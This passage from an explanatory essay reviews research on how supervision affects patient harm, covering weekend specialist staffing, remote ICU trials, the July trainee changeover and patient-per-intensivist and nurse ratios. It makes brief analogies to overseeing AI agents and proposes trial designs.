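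A large research project called HiSLAC (High-intensity Specialist Led Acute Care) examined that explanation. For *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* (2016), Aldridge, Bion and colleagues asked specialists at 115 hospital trusts how many hours they had spent on emergency patients on one Sunday and one Wednesday in June 2014. The typical trust provided 48% as many specialist hours per emergency admission on the Sunday as on the Wednesday. Patients admitted at weekends had 10% higher odds of dying than those admitted on weekdays (interval 8% to 11%).

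The trusts that lost the most specialist time on Sundays did not have the largest weekend increase in deaths, although they should have if the missing specialists caused the extra deaths. The correlation between the two was −0.04, where −1 would be a perfect match in the expected direction and 0 means no relationship. With 115 trusts, the data are consistent with a true correlation from about −0.22 to 0.14.

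This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a poor measure of staffing would hide a real link. Only 45% of the specialists replied, they estimated their own hours, and the survey covered a single weekend. When managers separately estimated specialist hours in the main emergency departments and wards, their estimates correlated only moderately with the survey (0.41 and 0.48). Almost every trust also had far fewer specialists on Sunday, which left few well-staffed trusts for comparison.

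The project's later work avoided some of these problems by counting errors directly. For *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, 79 reviewers read the records of 4,000 emergency patients at 20 trusts. Errors and the harm they caused were not significantly more common at weekends. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, care improved on both weekdays and weekends, and the odds of the kind of error doctors most influence fell by 22%. *Hospital emergency care is as good at the weekend as on weekdays*, a summary by the project's funder, NIHR, recommends better care in the community so that fewer people become ill enough to need emergency admission.

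So the weekend deaths probably depend more on which patients arrive than on which doctors are there. *Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?* also reports that trusts which reorganised around seven-day services did no better on average than the others. It suggests that some may have improved weekends at the expense of weekdays, since they had to spread the same money over more days.

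The US study *Is the presence of medical trainees associated with increased mortality* leaves some room for doubt. It reports that the death rate after weekend admission was highest in hospitals with many trainees, and gives supervision as a possible reason. These hospitals also tend to treat the most complicated patients, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

### Intensive care from a distance

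Remote intensive care goes further than phone cover. Specialists at a central site use video links and patients' data to advise staff in several hospitals, so one team can oversee many units. Remote cover can also replace specialists who used to work on site. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* describes a 24-bed unit in Ohio that switched from having specialists in the building around the clock to using remote cover at night. The unit went from nine specialist doctors to five, and from eight advanced practice nurses to ten.

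*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reports on TELESCOPE, the first randomised trial of remote intensive care to measure patients' outcomes. The trial covered 17,024 patients in 30 Brazilian units that did not routinely have daily rounds led by a qualified intensivist. In one arm, an intensivist led daily rounds by video and met the staff monthly to review the unit's performance. The other units continued their usual care.

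Patients with remote rounds stayed in intensive care for an average of 8.1 days, compared with 7.1 days for the others. After adjustment, their stays were 8.2% longer, but this difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer). Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly either. These units showed no clear benefit even though Wallace's results suggest that specialists help most where there are few of them. A remote intensivist can recommend a treatment, but the local staff still have to notice changes between rounds and carry out the plan, and a daily video call may not help much with either.

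TELESCOPE tested a daily visit, not continuous monitoring, and did not vary how many patients each remote specialist covered, so it gives no oversight ratio to apply to AI agents. A second trial, TELESCOPE 2, ran in 25 Brazilian units from January 2024 to January 2026 and added remote support from nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists. The trial's *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* describes the best way to deliver remote intensive care as "still to be determined". No results seem to have appeared yet.

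### A trial that would settle the dispute

Most of this evidence suggests that a senior doctor's presence adds little when trainees are competent, have to call about serious events and can get the senior to come in. It comes mainly from well-staffed hospitals, and none of it shows how many trainees or patients one doctor can cover by phone. In Philadelphia, there were so few calls that an intensivist at home could perhaps have covered another unit, but nobody tried that.

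A better trial would randomly assign many hospitals, for several months at a time, to have a senior doctor either in the building or on call overnight. It would include hospitals with weak daytime cover and keep the number of handovers the same in both arms. Within each arm, some hospitals would require trainees to call about a fixed list of events, and others would let trainees decide when to call. That would show whether presence helps only because trainees are reluctant to phone. The trial would also vary the number of patients per senior doctor, for example 25, 50 and 100, since a doctor who can handle two calls a night may not be able to handle eight.

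Deaths alone would be a poor measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction from the Philadelphia death rate, a trial comparing just two arms would need about 56,000 patients, 35 times as many as Kerlin and colleagues had. It would need even more to allow for differences between hospitals. Serious medical errors are common enough that a trial measuring them would need far fewer patients, but the reviewers judging the errors must not know which arrangement was in place. The researchers should also record every critical event, whether the trainee called, how long the senior took to respond, and how long the patient waited for treatment.

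## Whether harm rises in July, when trainees are newest

Studies of night cover vary where the senior doctor is and keep the trainees the same. At US teaching hospitals, it is mainly the trainees who change at the start of each July. The most experienced ones leave, new interns arrive from medical school, and the rest move up a year into harder jobs. In a three-year programme with equal numbers in each year, the trainees' average experience falls from two years to one. The senior doctors are mostly the same people in the same numbers.

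This makes July a natural experiment, in which one factor changes and most others stay the same without a researcher arranging it. The oversight ratio stays about the same, but the trainees are much less experienced. If senior doctors had little attention to spare in June, more patients should come to harm in July.

Young, Ranji and colleagues (2011), in *July Effect*, call the yearly changeover of trainees "cohort turnover" and say that few other organisations go through it, apart from military units in combat and political administrations. A company that moves all its AI agents to a new model at once does something similar. Besides bringing in inexperienced trainees, the changeover breaks up teams, and many of the newcomers don't know the hospital. Young and colleagues cite a study by Haller and colleagues in which undesirable events during anaesthesia were as common among fifth-year trainees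 who were new to the hospital as among interns. A rise in harm in July could therefore come from unfamiliar surroundings as well as from lack of skill.

### Removing the effect of the season

Hospital death rates change with the seasons, regardless of who is on the ward. Bakinde, Dairo and colleagues (2025) examined 5.6 million US admissions from 2021 in *Systemic and Seasonal Drivers of Hospital Mortality*. They found that 4.0% of patients died in January to March, 2.7% in April to June and 3.6% in July to September. They conclude that this refutes the July effect, because the death rate was lower in summer than in winter. But the summer rate was also a third higher than the spring rate. We can't learn much about trainees from either comparison, because more than 90% of the records did not show whether the hospital was a teaching hospital, and 2021 was a pandemic year.

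Better studies compare the change in outcomes between spring and July at teaching hospitals with the change over the same months at hospitals without trainees, a method called difference-in-differences.

*Reassessing the July Effect*, by Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, compares July and August with the rest of the year in both teaching and non-teaching hospitals. For example, the odds that a pneumonia patient had to return to hospital within 30 days were 1.09 times as high in those two months in teaching hospitals, and 1.12 times as high in non-teaching hospitals. The ratio is 1.09 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.97, so the rise was slightly smaller in teaching hospitals, which does not suggest a July effect. This comparison works only if the season affects both kinds of hospital equally, which may not be true if their patients differ.

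### Two reviews that seem to disagree

Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies published between 1989 and 2010 and concluded that deaths rise and efficiency falls at the changeover. Only six of the 27 studies that reported deaths found an increase, but the reviewers gave more weight to the 11 better studies, which adjusted for trends over time and in most cases had a comparison group of non-teaching hospitals or services. Five of those 11 found an increase, compared with one of the 16 weaker studies.

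Study size probably explains part of this. The reviewers estimated that a study needs about 48,000 patients to detect a 10% difference in deaths, and the weaker studies averaged about 21,000. Six of the better studies were large enough, and four of those found more deaths. The increases in the better studies ranged from 4.3%, in Huckman and Barro's comparison of US hospitals, to 34% higher odds of death. In *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work*, Jen and colleagues compared the last week of the academic year with the first in England, where new doctors start on the first Wednesday of August. Deaths rose among medical patients but not among surgical ones. The 39 studies differed too much for Young and colleagues to combine them into a single estimate.

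Zogg and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2019 and found 113 studies, of which 92 (81%) reported no July effect. Most of the rest had mixed results or found lower efficiency. Unlike the earlier reviewers, they pooled the results, and found odds ratios of 1.01 for death (interval 0.98 to 1.05) and 1.01 for major complications (0.99 to 1.04). They also analysed nearly six million admissions for seven conditions and found no July effect on readmissions. They suggest that researchers stop doing such studies.

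Hospitals do not seem to have become safer in July between the two reviews, since Zogg and colleagues found no trend in the results over 30 years. The number of studies changed, and so did the way the reviewers combined them. The 81% is weak evidence by itself, because a study too small to detect an effect counts as finding none. The pooled estimate is much better evidence, but it contradicts the earlier review less than it seems to, because its interval includes Huckman and Barro's 4.3%. Zogg and colleagues rated about half of their studies as fair or poor. Without those, the odds ratio was 1.02, with a wider interval of 0.96 to 1.08.

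Some of the pooled studies also had no non-teaching hospitals for comparison. In studies that compared the start of the academic year with the rest of it, patients at the start had slightly lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.96). The most likely reason is that the rest of the year includes winter. In studies that compared the start with only the last quarter, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.96 to 1.11).

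Together, the reviews rule out a large average effect but not a small one. If 2.7% of patients normally die, an odds ratio of 1.05 would mean about one more death for every 760 patients.

### Patients at high risk

A small average effect could hide a large effect in a few patients, as with overlapping surgery. Suppose teaching hospitals admit 100,000 patients in May and another 100,000 in July, and 2,000 in each month are at high risk. If the death rate among high-risk patients rises from 19% in May to 23% in July, their deaths rise from 380 to 460. If 2% of the other 98,000 die in each month, that adds 1,960 deaths to both totals. The overall death rate then rises from 2.34% to 2.42%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Within the high-risk group, chance alone would produce a gap of 80 or more deaths only about one time in 500.

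The arrival of new trainees may have increased deaths among high-risk heart attack patients in the US between 2002 and 2008. Among the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk of death, the death rate in 98 teaching-intensive hospitals was 18.8% in May and 22.7% in July. In 1,353 other hospitals, the rate hardly changed. If new trainees caused the difference, about one in every 28 of these high-risk patients died because of the changeover. Lower-risk patients were no worse off in July. For high-risk patients, the teaching hospitals had a lower death rate than the other hospitals in May and about the same rate in July.

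Later data make a large effect across all teaching hospitals harder to believe. *No "July Effect" in the management and outcomes of acute myocardial infarction* (Patlolla, Truesdell and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.3 million heart attack admissions from 2000 to 2017. In teaching hospitals, 5.8% of patients died in May and 5.6% in July, and the comparison with non-teaching hospitals showed no July effect. If a quarter of the patients in the earlier teaching-intensive hospitals were at high risk, those hospitals' overall death rate would have risen from about 6.3% to 7.1%. The 2023 study included all kinds of teaching hospitals and did not report high-risk patients separately, so the effect could still exist where trainees do most of the work.

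Celdir, Wehby and colleagues (2025), in *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients*, studied high-risk patients with severe complications of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), about a fifth of whom die in hospital. The table compares their results with those for heart attacks. The last column is the change in teaching hospitals minus the change in other hospitals, in percentage points.

| Patients | Deaths in teaching hospitals, May → July | Deaths in other hospitals, May → July | Difference |
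| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack, high risk | 18.8% → 22.7% | 22.5% → 22.8% | +3.6 |
| Heart attack, lower risk | 2.1% → 1.9% | 2.7% → 2.8% | −0.3 |
| Cirrhosis, severe complications | 21.5% → 21.8% | 18.8% → 20.8% | −1.7 |

For the cirrhosis patients, the adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.87 (0.72 to 1.06), which is fairly good evidence against a large rise in deaths. Celdir and colleagues found that patients with severe complications stayed 19% longer in July relative to non-teaching hospitals. That figure looks too high, because their separate results for the two kinds of hospital imply about 9%. The relative increase also came from stays getting shorter in non-teaching hospitals, not longer in teaching hospitals.

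The most recent study, *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* (Adenusi, Asifat and colleagues, 2026), covers bleeding from the upper gut, another emergency. The odds of death in July and August were 1.10 times those in May and June, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.40, which is consistent with both no effect and a serious one. The study has no comparison with non-teaching hospitals, and its table of deaths includes more patients than the study's stated total of 53,710.

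Studies of heart surgery also disagree. Young and colleagues cite a study by Shuhaiber and colleagues in which more patients died after complex heart operations during changeover months, though not after simple bypass surgery. AONL's *Study debunks 'July effect'* summarises a later review of 470,000 heart procedures, which found no difference in deaths, complications or length of stay. So a July effect is most plausible among high-risk patients, but researchers have not consistently found one there.

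### Fatal medication errors

An effect limited to one kind of mistake can also disappear from an average. Phillips and Barker searched 62 million US death certificates from 1979 to 2006 for deaths caused mainly by medication errors. In counties with teaching hospitals, these deaths inside medical institutions were 10% above the expected number in July (interval 6% to 14%) and were not elevated in any other month. In other counties, they were 3% above the expected number in July (0% to 7%). Regions with more teaching hospitals had larger July spikes.

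Summer weather and holidays do not easily explain the pattern, because they would affect all counties. But death certificates do not show who made the error, and the category includes accidental overdoses, so some patients may have taken the drug before they reached hospital. Neither deaths from surgical errors nor deaths from all causes combined rose in July. The study counted about 380 additional July deaths over more than two decades, or fewer than 20 a year nationwide, which is too few for any study of overall death rates to detect.

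In a reply titled *July Spike in Fatal Medication Errors*, Keller (2011) suggested that poor coordination between trainees and the rest of the staff might matter more than the trainees' inexperience. Keller proposed testing this at hospitals where trainees do their first hospital rotation in August or later. If inexperience causes the errors, the spike should follow the first rotation, and if the general disruption of the changeover causes them, it should stay in July. Nobody seems to have published this analysis.

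### Whether senior doctors compensate

Death rates may also stay flat in July because senior doctors watch new trainees more closely until they improve. Each trainee would then take up more of the supervisor's attention that month, even though the official ratio had not changed. Flat death rates therefore don't prove that one senior doctor can safely oversee as many beginners as experienced trainees.

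Many doctors believe that hospitals supervise trainees more closely in July. Young and colleagues know of programmes that try to have their "best" senior doctors on duty that month, but they call this anecdotal. UCSF listed more supervision of trainees among its measures against the July effect. According to AONL, the heart surgery researchers credited "direct and strict" supervision of new arrivals. Zogg and colleagues mention several possibilities, including extra vigilance by seniors, help from nurses, and more cautious trainees. They add that beginners may have little direct access to patients.

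Almost no studies of the July changeover have measured supervision. Only one of the 39 studies in the 2011 review reported whether supervision changed during the changeover, and only one adjusted for the level of supervision. The studies from 2025 and 2026 used hospital discharge data and did not measure supervision either.

*A Nationwide Study of the "July Effect" Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage* found that in US teaching hospitals in 2018, the odds of heavy bleeding after childbirth were highest in October to December, not in July to September. One suggested reason is that supervisors have relaxed by autumn, while trainees are still fairly new. That would fit the idea that closer supervision makes up for trainees' inexperience in July, but the study did not measure supervision, and without non-teaching hospitals for comparison it could not rule out a seasonal cause.

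*The Impact of In-house Attending Surgeon Supervision* (Inaba, Hauch and colleagues, 2013) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared the first two months of the academic year with the last two at a Los Angeles trauma centre, before and after the hospital began keeping a senior surgeon in the building 24 hours a day.

| Period | Preventable complications, July and August | Preventable complications, May and June | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
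| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002–2006, before | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) |
| 2007–2009, after | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.3) |

The July spike almost disappeared and complications at the end of the year stayed the same, as we would expect if senior surgeons mainly prevent beginners' mistakes. But by a rough calculation from the published intervals, chance would produce a change this large between the two periods about one time in 15. The second interval is also surprisingly narrow for a shorter period, so the real uncertainty may be greater. Other improvements at the hospital after 2006 could also have contributed. Deaths showed no clear July effect in either period.

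It is also unclear when the closer supervision began. *Complications and death at the start of the new academic year* (Inaba, Recinos and Teixeira, 2010) is an earlier analysis, apparently from the same centre. According to a summary of it, senior surgeons were already present around the clock, and there were still more complications early in the year. If the summary is right, constant senior presence did not prevent the rise. The Philadelphia trial also found no sign that an overnight intensivist helped more when trainees were newest.

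The Los Angeles hospital increased supervision for the whole year. If its result is correct, it shows that more supervision can remove a July effect, but not that other hospitals provide more supervision each July.

### How to tell harmless inexperience from compensation

The ordinary checks on interns' orders that Hopkins and Secrest pointed to might catch enough of the additional mistakes to keep death rates flat, even without extra effort in July. Zogg and colleagues found four studies in which near misses, medication errors or other undesirable events were more common when trainees were new, which suggests that inexperience leads to more mistakes, even if few of them are fatal.

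To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same teams from May to September, record trainees' first decisions before anyone corrects them, and have reviewers judge those decisions without knowing the month. If inexperience is harmless, the decisions should be about as good in July as in May. If they are worse in July but patients do equally well, someone is catching the mistakes. The researchers would also need to record how many hours seniors spent with each trainee, how many plans they changed and how often trainees called. More senior time per trainee in July would suggest that seniors were compensating for inexperience. The same amount would suggest that their ordinary checks were catching the mistakes.

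A randomised trial could go further by giving half of the participating hospitals extra senior cover every July. If patients there had fewer serious medical errors than patients in the other half, that would show that usual July supervision fails to prevent some avoidable harm. If they did not, the records of trainees' first decisions would still be needed to tell whether the trainees' inexperience was harmless or existing checks were already catching their mistakes. The trial should also follow the seniors' other patients, who may get less attention while their doctors are busy with the new interns.

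## Whether deaths rise past a certain number of patients per intensive care specialist

Each July, senior doctors have less experienced trainees but about as many patients as before. Researchers in intensive care have instead studied differences in the number of patients per specialist, which varies widely between hospitals and from day to day. If deaths rise once a specialist has more than a certain number of patients, that number would be a measured limit on how much one expert can oversee.

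Recommended limits have little evidence behind them. Kahn, Yabes and colleagues (2023), in *Intensivist physician-to-patient ratios and mortality in the intensive care unit*, give 14 patients as the recommended US maximum. Academic intensivists surveyed about when care and teaching begin to suffer named the same figure. In France, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* suggests no more than six beds per doctor by day and 14 at night, and labels both as expert opinion.

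### What the ratio counts

The number of patients per intensive care specialist indirectly measures cases per supervisor, since nurses, trainees and assistants give most of the care. *How Are Adult ICUs Staffed Across the United States* (Gershengorn, 2024) reports a survey of 596 units. Of these, 77.7% had nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who do many of a doctor's tasks, and in 89.6% a nurse usually looked after two patients on ventilators.

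The number of other doctors also varies. *The intensive care unit balancing act* (Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch, 2026) reports that the median unit in Australia and New Zealand has 8.0 beds per intensivist but only 3.0 patients per doctor of any grade. An intensivist with 12 patients and three good trainees may therefore have fewer decisions to make than one with eight patients and no trainees.

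The ratio usually counts everyone the intensivist treats in a day, not just the patients present at one moment. In an example from the French guidelines, an intensivist with eight full beds discharges two patients and admits two more, so the ratio for that day is 10.

### The UK study and its U-shaped curve

The best evidence for a safe maximum comes from the UK. In *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient-to-Intensivist Ratios With Hospital Mortality*, Gershengorn, Harrison and colleagues (2017) examined 49,686 adults in 94 units with a single intensivist on duty by day. For each patient, they averaged the intensivist's daily number of patients over the stay. The median of these averages was 8.5 patients.

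The researchers expected deaths to rise with the number of patients per intensive care specialist, but deaths followed a U-shaped curve. After adjustment, an average patient's risk of dying in hospital was 22% at the lowest ratio, 15% at 7.5 patients per specialist and 19% at the highest ratio (P = .003).

An ordinary regression could have missed this, because it fits a straight line. If 20% of patients died at ratios of 4 and 12 but only 15% at a ratio of 8, the best straight line would be flat, and the ratio would seem not to matter. The researchers instead used a restricted cubic spline, which joins short curves smoothly at points called knots, so the fitted line can bend to follow the data.

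The risk of death follows a smooth curve that is lowest at 7.5 patients per intensivist, with no point at which it suddenly jumps. Taken literally, the curve means that having too few patients is more dangerous than having too many. Above 7.5, the risk rose by four percentage points over 16 additional patients, or about a quarter of a point for each. Below 7.5, it rose by seven points as the ratio fell to 1, or more than one point for each patient fewer. But half of the patients had ratios between 6.9 and 10.8, so the estimates for the extremes, at 1 and 23.5 patients per intensivist, depend on far fewer people.

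In an interview, *What Is Right Ratio of Patients to Critical Care Specialists in ICUs*, Gershengorn said that the study could not prove causality and had no information about nurses, trainees or other staff. If units with many patients per specialist also had fewer nurses, the shortage of nurses could explain the rise in deaths.

### Why both ends of the curve might be worse

Thomasian and colleagues suggest that intensivists with few patients get too little practice. Studies of surgery and of patients on ventilators have found better results where staff treat more such patients. But practice depends on how many patients a doctor treats in a year, not in a day. An intensivist who has five patients a day for 200 days gets as much practice as one who has 10 a day for 100 days.

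An intensivist with a low ratio may also have work outside the unit. In almost a quarter of the Australian and New Zealand units that Gershengorn's team studied later, the intensivist had duties elsewhere in the hospital at the same time. A doctor with five patients in the unit and frequent calls from the emergency department may be busier than one with 10 patients and no calls. Hospitals may also give an intensivist fewer patients because those patients are exceptionally ill, in ways that don't appear in the records.

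At high ratios, the obvious explanation is lack of time. Thomasian and colleagues cite research on ward rounds in which patients discussed later got less time. They also point out that even the simplest patient needs notes and a family update. Suppose an intensivist has 10 hours a day for patients, and these tasks take 20 minutes per patient. With 12 patients, each gets 50 minutes, which leaves 30 for examining the patient and thinking about the treatment. With 20 patients, each gets 30 minutes, which leaves only 10.

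### Three studies that found no threshold

Gershengorn, Pilcher and colleagues expected to find the same curve in Australia and New Zealand. The main analysis in *Association of patient-to-intensivist ratio with hospital mortality in Australia and New Zealand* (2022) covered 91,206 patients in 73 units. The researchers divided the number of patients in the unit by the number of intensivists on duty and averaged the result over each patient's stay. Using a spline with four knots, they found no link between this ratio and deaths. Adding information about other doctors, nurses and support staff did not change the result. They also found no link among 27,380 patients in units with one intensivist, a group chosen to resemble the UK study.

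Kahn and colleagues thought that averages of this kind might hide the harm. An intensivist who has six patients on three days and 18 on the fourth averages nine, the same as one who has nine every day. Unit averages also miss intensivists who work in two units on the same day. The researchers therefore used the time stamps on doctors' daily notes to reconstruct the daily patient lists of 248 intensivists in 29 units of one US health system. The lists averaged 11.8 patients.

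Each additional patient per specialist was associated with a 1.3% lower daily risk of death (hazard ratio 0.987, interval 0.968 to 1.007). If the effect is the same for each additional patient, five more patients would raise that risk by at most 3.5%, based on the upper end of the interval. The result was similar when the researchers compared patients only with others in the same unit, so differences between units are unlikely to explain why no large harm appeared.

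That estimate assumes a steady trend, so Kahn and colleagues also grouped the patient lists into four bands by size. Compared with days when the intensivist had one to seven patients, the hazard ratio was 1.00 for eight to 11 patients, 0.90 for 12 to 15, and 0.89 for 16 or more. There is no sign of a U-shaped relationship, but the interval for the top band runs from 0.65 to 1.23, so a substantial increase in deaths remains possible. A separate test of the recommended maximum found no increase in deaths on days with more than 14 patients (0.955, interval 0.795 to 1.148).

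The latest study, *Association of ICU patient-to-clinician ratios with mortality across two US health systems* (Gershengorn, Anesi and colleagues, 2025), went back to averaging the ratio over each patient's stay and using a four-knot spline. It found no link between deaths and the number of patients per intensivist, respiratory therapist or pharmacist.

| Study | Patients | Ratio | Typical ratio | Allowance for a curve | Link with deaths |
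| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 2017 | 49,686 | Patients of the unit's one intensivist, averaged over the stay | Median 8.5 | Spline | Fewest deaths at 7.5 (P = .003) |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2022 | 91,206 | Patients in the unit divided by intensivists, averaged over the stay | Median 7.8 | Spline | None found (P = .40) |
| One US system, 2023 | 51,656 | Each intensivist's own list, day by day | Mean 11.8 | Four bands and two cut-offs | None found (P = .20) |
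| Two US systems, 2025 | 45,036 | Patients per intensivist, averaged over the stay | Mean 9.3 | Spline | None found (P = .24) |

### Whether sicker patients explain the disagreement

In the Australian study, Gershengorn and colleagues proposed that the number of patients per specialist affects deaths only where patients are very ill. The UK patients had an average predicted risk of death of 24.1%, compared with 7.6% in Australia and New Zealand. A French study by Neuraz and colleagues is consistent with this proposal. Its patients had a predicted risk of 47.2%, and the odds of death during a shift were 2.0 times as high (interval 1.3 to 3.2) with more than 14 patients per doctor as with fewer than eight.

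The ratio could plausibly matter more when patients are severely ill, since more of a specialist's time is unlikely to save someone who would have survived anyway. This also fits the evidence on overlapping surgery, where harm appeared only in some groups of patients. But the 2025 study counts against it. All of its patients had sepsis or acute respiratory failure, and 21.5% died in hospital, not far below the 25.7% in the UK. If severe illness were enough to make the ratio matter, the study should probably have found a link between the ratio and deaths.

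Lack of data is not a good explanation either. The statistical power of a study of deaths depends mostly on how many people die. About 12,800 patients died in the UK study, compared with 7,712 in the main Australian analysis and 9,675 in the 2025 study. The Australian researchers could have missed a shallow curve, but the 2025 study did not have many fewer deaths than the UK one.

Differences between teams remain a possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues suggest that US units cope with busy days because protocols and checklists let other staff act without waiting for the intensivist, who can then concentrate on the patients most likely to benefit. Every unit in their study usually had one nurse for every two patients, and a trainee, nurse practitioner or physician assistant was involved on 56.6% of patient-days. However, the number of patients per intensivist seemed to matter no more when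 these helpers were absent, which weakens the idea that they were absorbing the extra work.

An older study by Dara and Afessa comes closer to an experiment. One US unit had 7.5, 9.5, 12 and 15 beds per intensivist in four different periods. *Intensivist to bed ratio impacts length of stay in the medical ICU* reports that the nurses' ratios and the intensivists' duties stayed the same, and that the 2,492 patients were about equally ill in each period. Deaths did not differ, but patients stayed longer at 15 beds per intensivist, according to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*. Slower decisions could explain the longer stays. If so, counting deaths would miss an early effect of giving each supervisor more patients. But a study of one unit can't rule out the effects of other changes over time.

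### Patients per nurse

The evidence on nurses is more consistent. Aiken and colleagues reported in 2002 that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% higher risk of death in hospital, and one of them repeats the result in AFT's *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*. If the increases multiply, patients whose nurse has eight patients instead of four would have a 31% higher risk (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31). AFT is a union that represents nurses, but much other research has similar results. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a 2014 review of 35 studies that found strong evidence linking low nurse staffing with more deaths.

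Almost all of those 35 studies compared hospitals or wards at one time, so the well-staffed hospitals may have been better in other ways too. A staffing law allows a fairer test because it changes staffing in hospitals that might not have done so themselves. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum numbers of nurses for many of its public hospitals, and McHugh, Aiken and colleagues published the results in 2021. According to a Korean study, *The Effect of Nurse Staffing on Patient Outcomes in Acute Care Hospitals*, the evidence on such laws shows fewer deaths within 30 days, fewer readmissions and shorter stays.

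Other researchers compare each ward with itself. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) studied 77,289 admissions to 82 Japanese wards and counted patients as understaffed if they received fewer hours of nursing than was usual for their ward. Among matched patients, 3.1% of the understaffed died, compared with 2.8% of the others, or about one more death for every 295 patients. The understaffed patients received only about half an hour less nursing a day. Higher mortality was linked to understaffing on day shifts but not on evening and night shifts.

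*Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* used a similar method to study 626,313 admissions in England. During the first five days of a stay, each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average was associated with an 8% higher risk of death (interval 7% to 9%). *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) covered the same number of admissions and found that filling the gaps with temporary staff removed only part of the extra risk. So the number of nurses isn't all that matters, perhaps because temporary nurses don't know the ward.

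Most of this research comes from general wards. Results from intensive care are more mixed. *Effect of Nursing Workload in Intensive Care Units* cites a meta-analysis of nine studies, some of them flawed, that found no significant link between nurse staffing and deaths.

Lee, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Are high nurse workload/staffing ratios associated with decreased survival*, looked for a threshold in nurses' workload, which they measured by the treatments each patient needed rather than by the number of patients. Two Hong Kong units kept admitting patients when nurses were off sick, so the load on each nurse varied partly by chance. Patients who spent at least one day in a unit with 52 or more points of work per nurse had about a third of the odds of surviving that other patients had (odds ratio 0.35, interval 0.16 to 0.79). But the load reached 52 on only two days, in one of the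 units, and affected 27 admissions, eight of which ended in death. That is too little evidence for a firm threshold, although measuring the work is better than counting patients.

### Doing the work and overseeing it

The contrast between nurses and intensivists could arise because nurses do the work and intensivists oversee it. A nurse who is busy with one patient cannot see another patient's blood pressure falling, and Lee and colleagues argue that extra nurses on one day cannot make up for a problem that nobody noticed on another. A busy intensivist can often deal with a question half an hour later, while someone else is with the patient. In ROSTERS, more patients per trainee probably led to more errors, which would fit this explanation.

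The effect seems to be smaller for intensivists than for nurses even when their patient numbers rise by the same proportion. A 20% increase is one more patient for a nurse with five and 2.4 more for an intensivist with 12. On the interval that Kahn and colleagues report, the intensivist's increase would raise the daily risk of death by at most 1.7%, compared with 7% for the nurse's. The comparison is rough, because the studies measured deaths differently and Kahn's method may have assigned some patients to the wrong intensivist, which would make a real effect look smaller.

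The line between doing the work and supervising it should not be drawn too sharply either. The French study examined nurses and doctors in the same units, and found more deaths both when a nurse had more than 2.5 patients and when a doctor had more than 14. The anaesthesia study found a small increase in harm when one supervisor covered more operations. Intensivists do some of the work themselves, such as difficult procedures and conversations with families, and nurses on many wards supervise assistants. None of these studies assigned either ratio at random, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

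Even if it is right, it applies only while the people at the bedside have enough time. An intensivist might manage 20 patients in a unit with plenty of nurses and experienced trainees, but be overwhelmed by 10 in a unit without them. In the Australian study, Gershengorn and colleagues warn against concluding that an intensivist can take on unlimited patients. Tran, an intensive care doctor who reviewed the study by Kahn and colleagues, adds that high caseloads might cause near misses, poorer teaching and burnout, none of which would show up in a count of deaths.

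### How to find a threshold

No particular maximum number of patients per specialist is well supported. The figure of 7.5 comes from one study that three later ones did not confirm. The French study found more deaths above 14 patients per doctor, but Kahn and colleagues did not. A threshold could still exist above the usual range. The median list in the busiest unit that Kahn and colleagues studied was 24 patients, and there is almost no evidence about numbers far above that.

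To find out whether deaths rise past a certain number of patients, researchers would need to assign caseloads at random. Units could rotate monthly through caseloads of about 8, 12, 16 and 20 patients per intensivist, with each unit keeping the same numbers of nurses, trainees and assistants throughout. Testing four caseloads instead of two would help researchers distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. If the death rate stayed flat from 8 to 16 patients and then jumped, the threshold would be between 16 and 20. If it rose by a similar amount at every step, there would be no natural limit, and hospitals would have to decide how much risk to accept. Giving half of the units an extra trainee would show whether the threshold moves when the intensivist has more help.

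Morioka and colleagues say that randomised trials of nurse staffing are often impractical or unethical. That objection is weaker for trials of intensivist staffing, because hospitals already use all four of these caseloads and nobody knows which is safest. Doctors could reduce a list at any time if they thought patients were in danger, and the researchers would record when this happened.

As with night cover, the trial should count serious medical errors, not just deaths. On the UK curve, moving from eight to 12 patients per specialist would add about one percentage point to a death rate of 15%. Even before allowing for differences between units, a trial comparing just those two levels would need about 41,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

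A cheaper first study could use hospitals that do not replace intensivists who call in sick. Their colleagues then have more patients for a reason unrelated to how ill the patients are. Researchers could use the method of Kahn and colleagues to find days with such absences in existing records and compare them with ordinary days in the same unit.

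## Why a study can miss the harm of thin supervision, or exaggerate it

The results of supervision studies differ partly by chance and partly because of **bias**, an error that tends to push a result in one direction. Including more patients reduces the effect of chance but not of bias, so a study of a million operations can still be wrong. Most biases in this field hide harm, but differences between hospitals can also exaggerate it.

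### Who works alone, and who steps in

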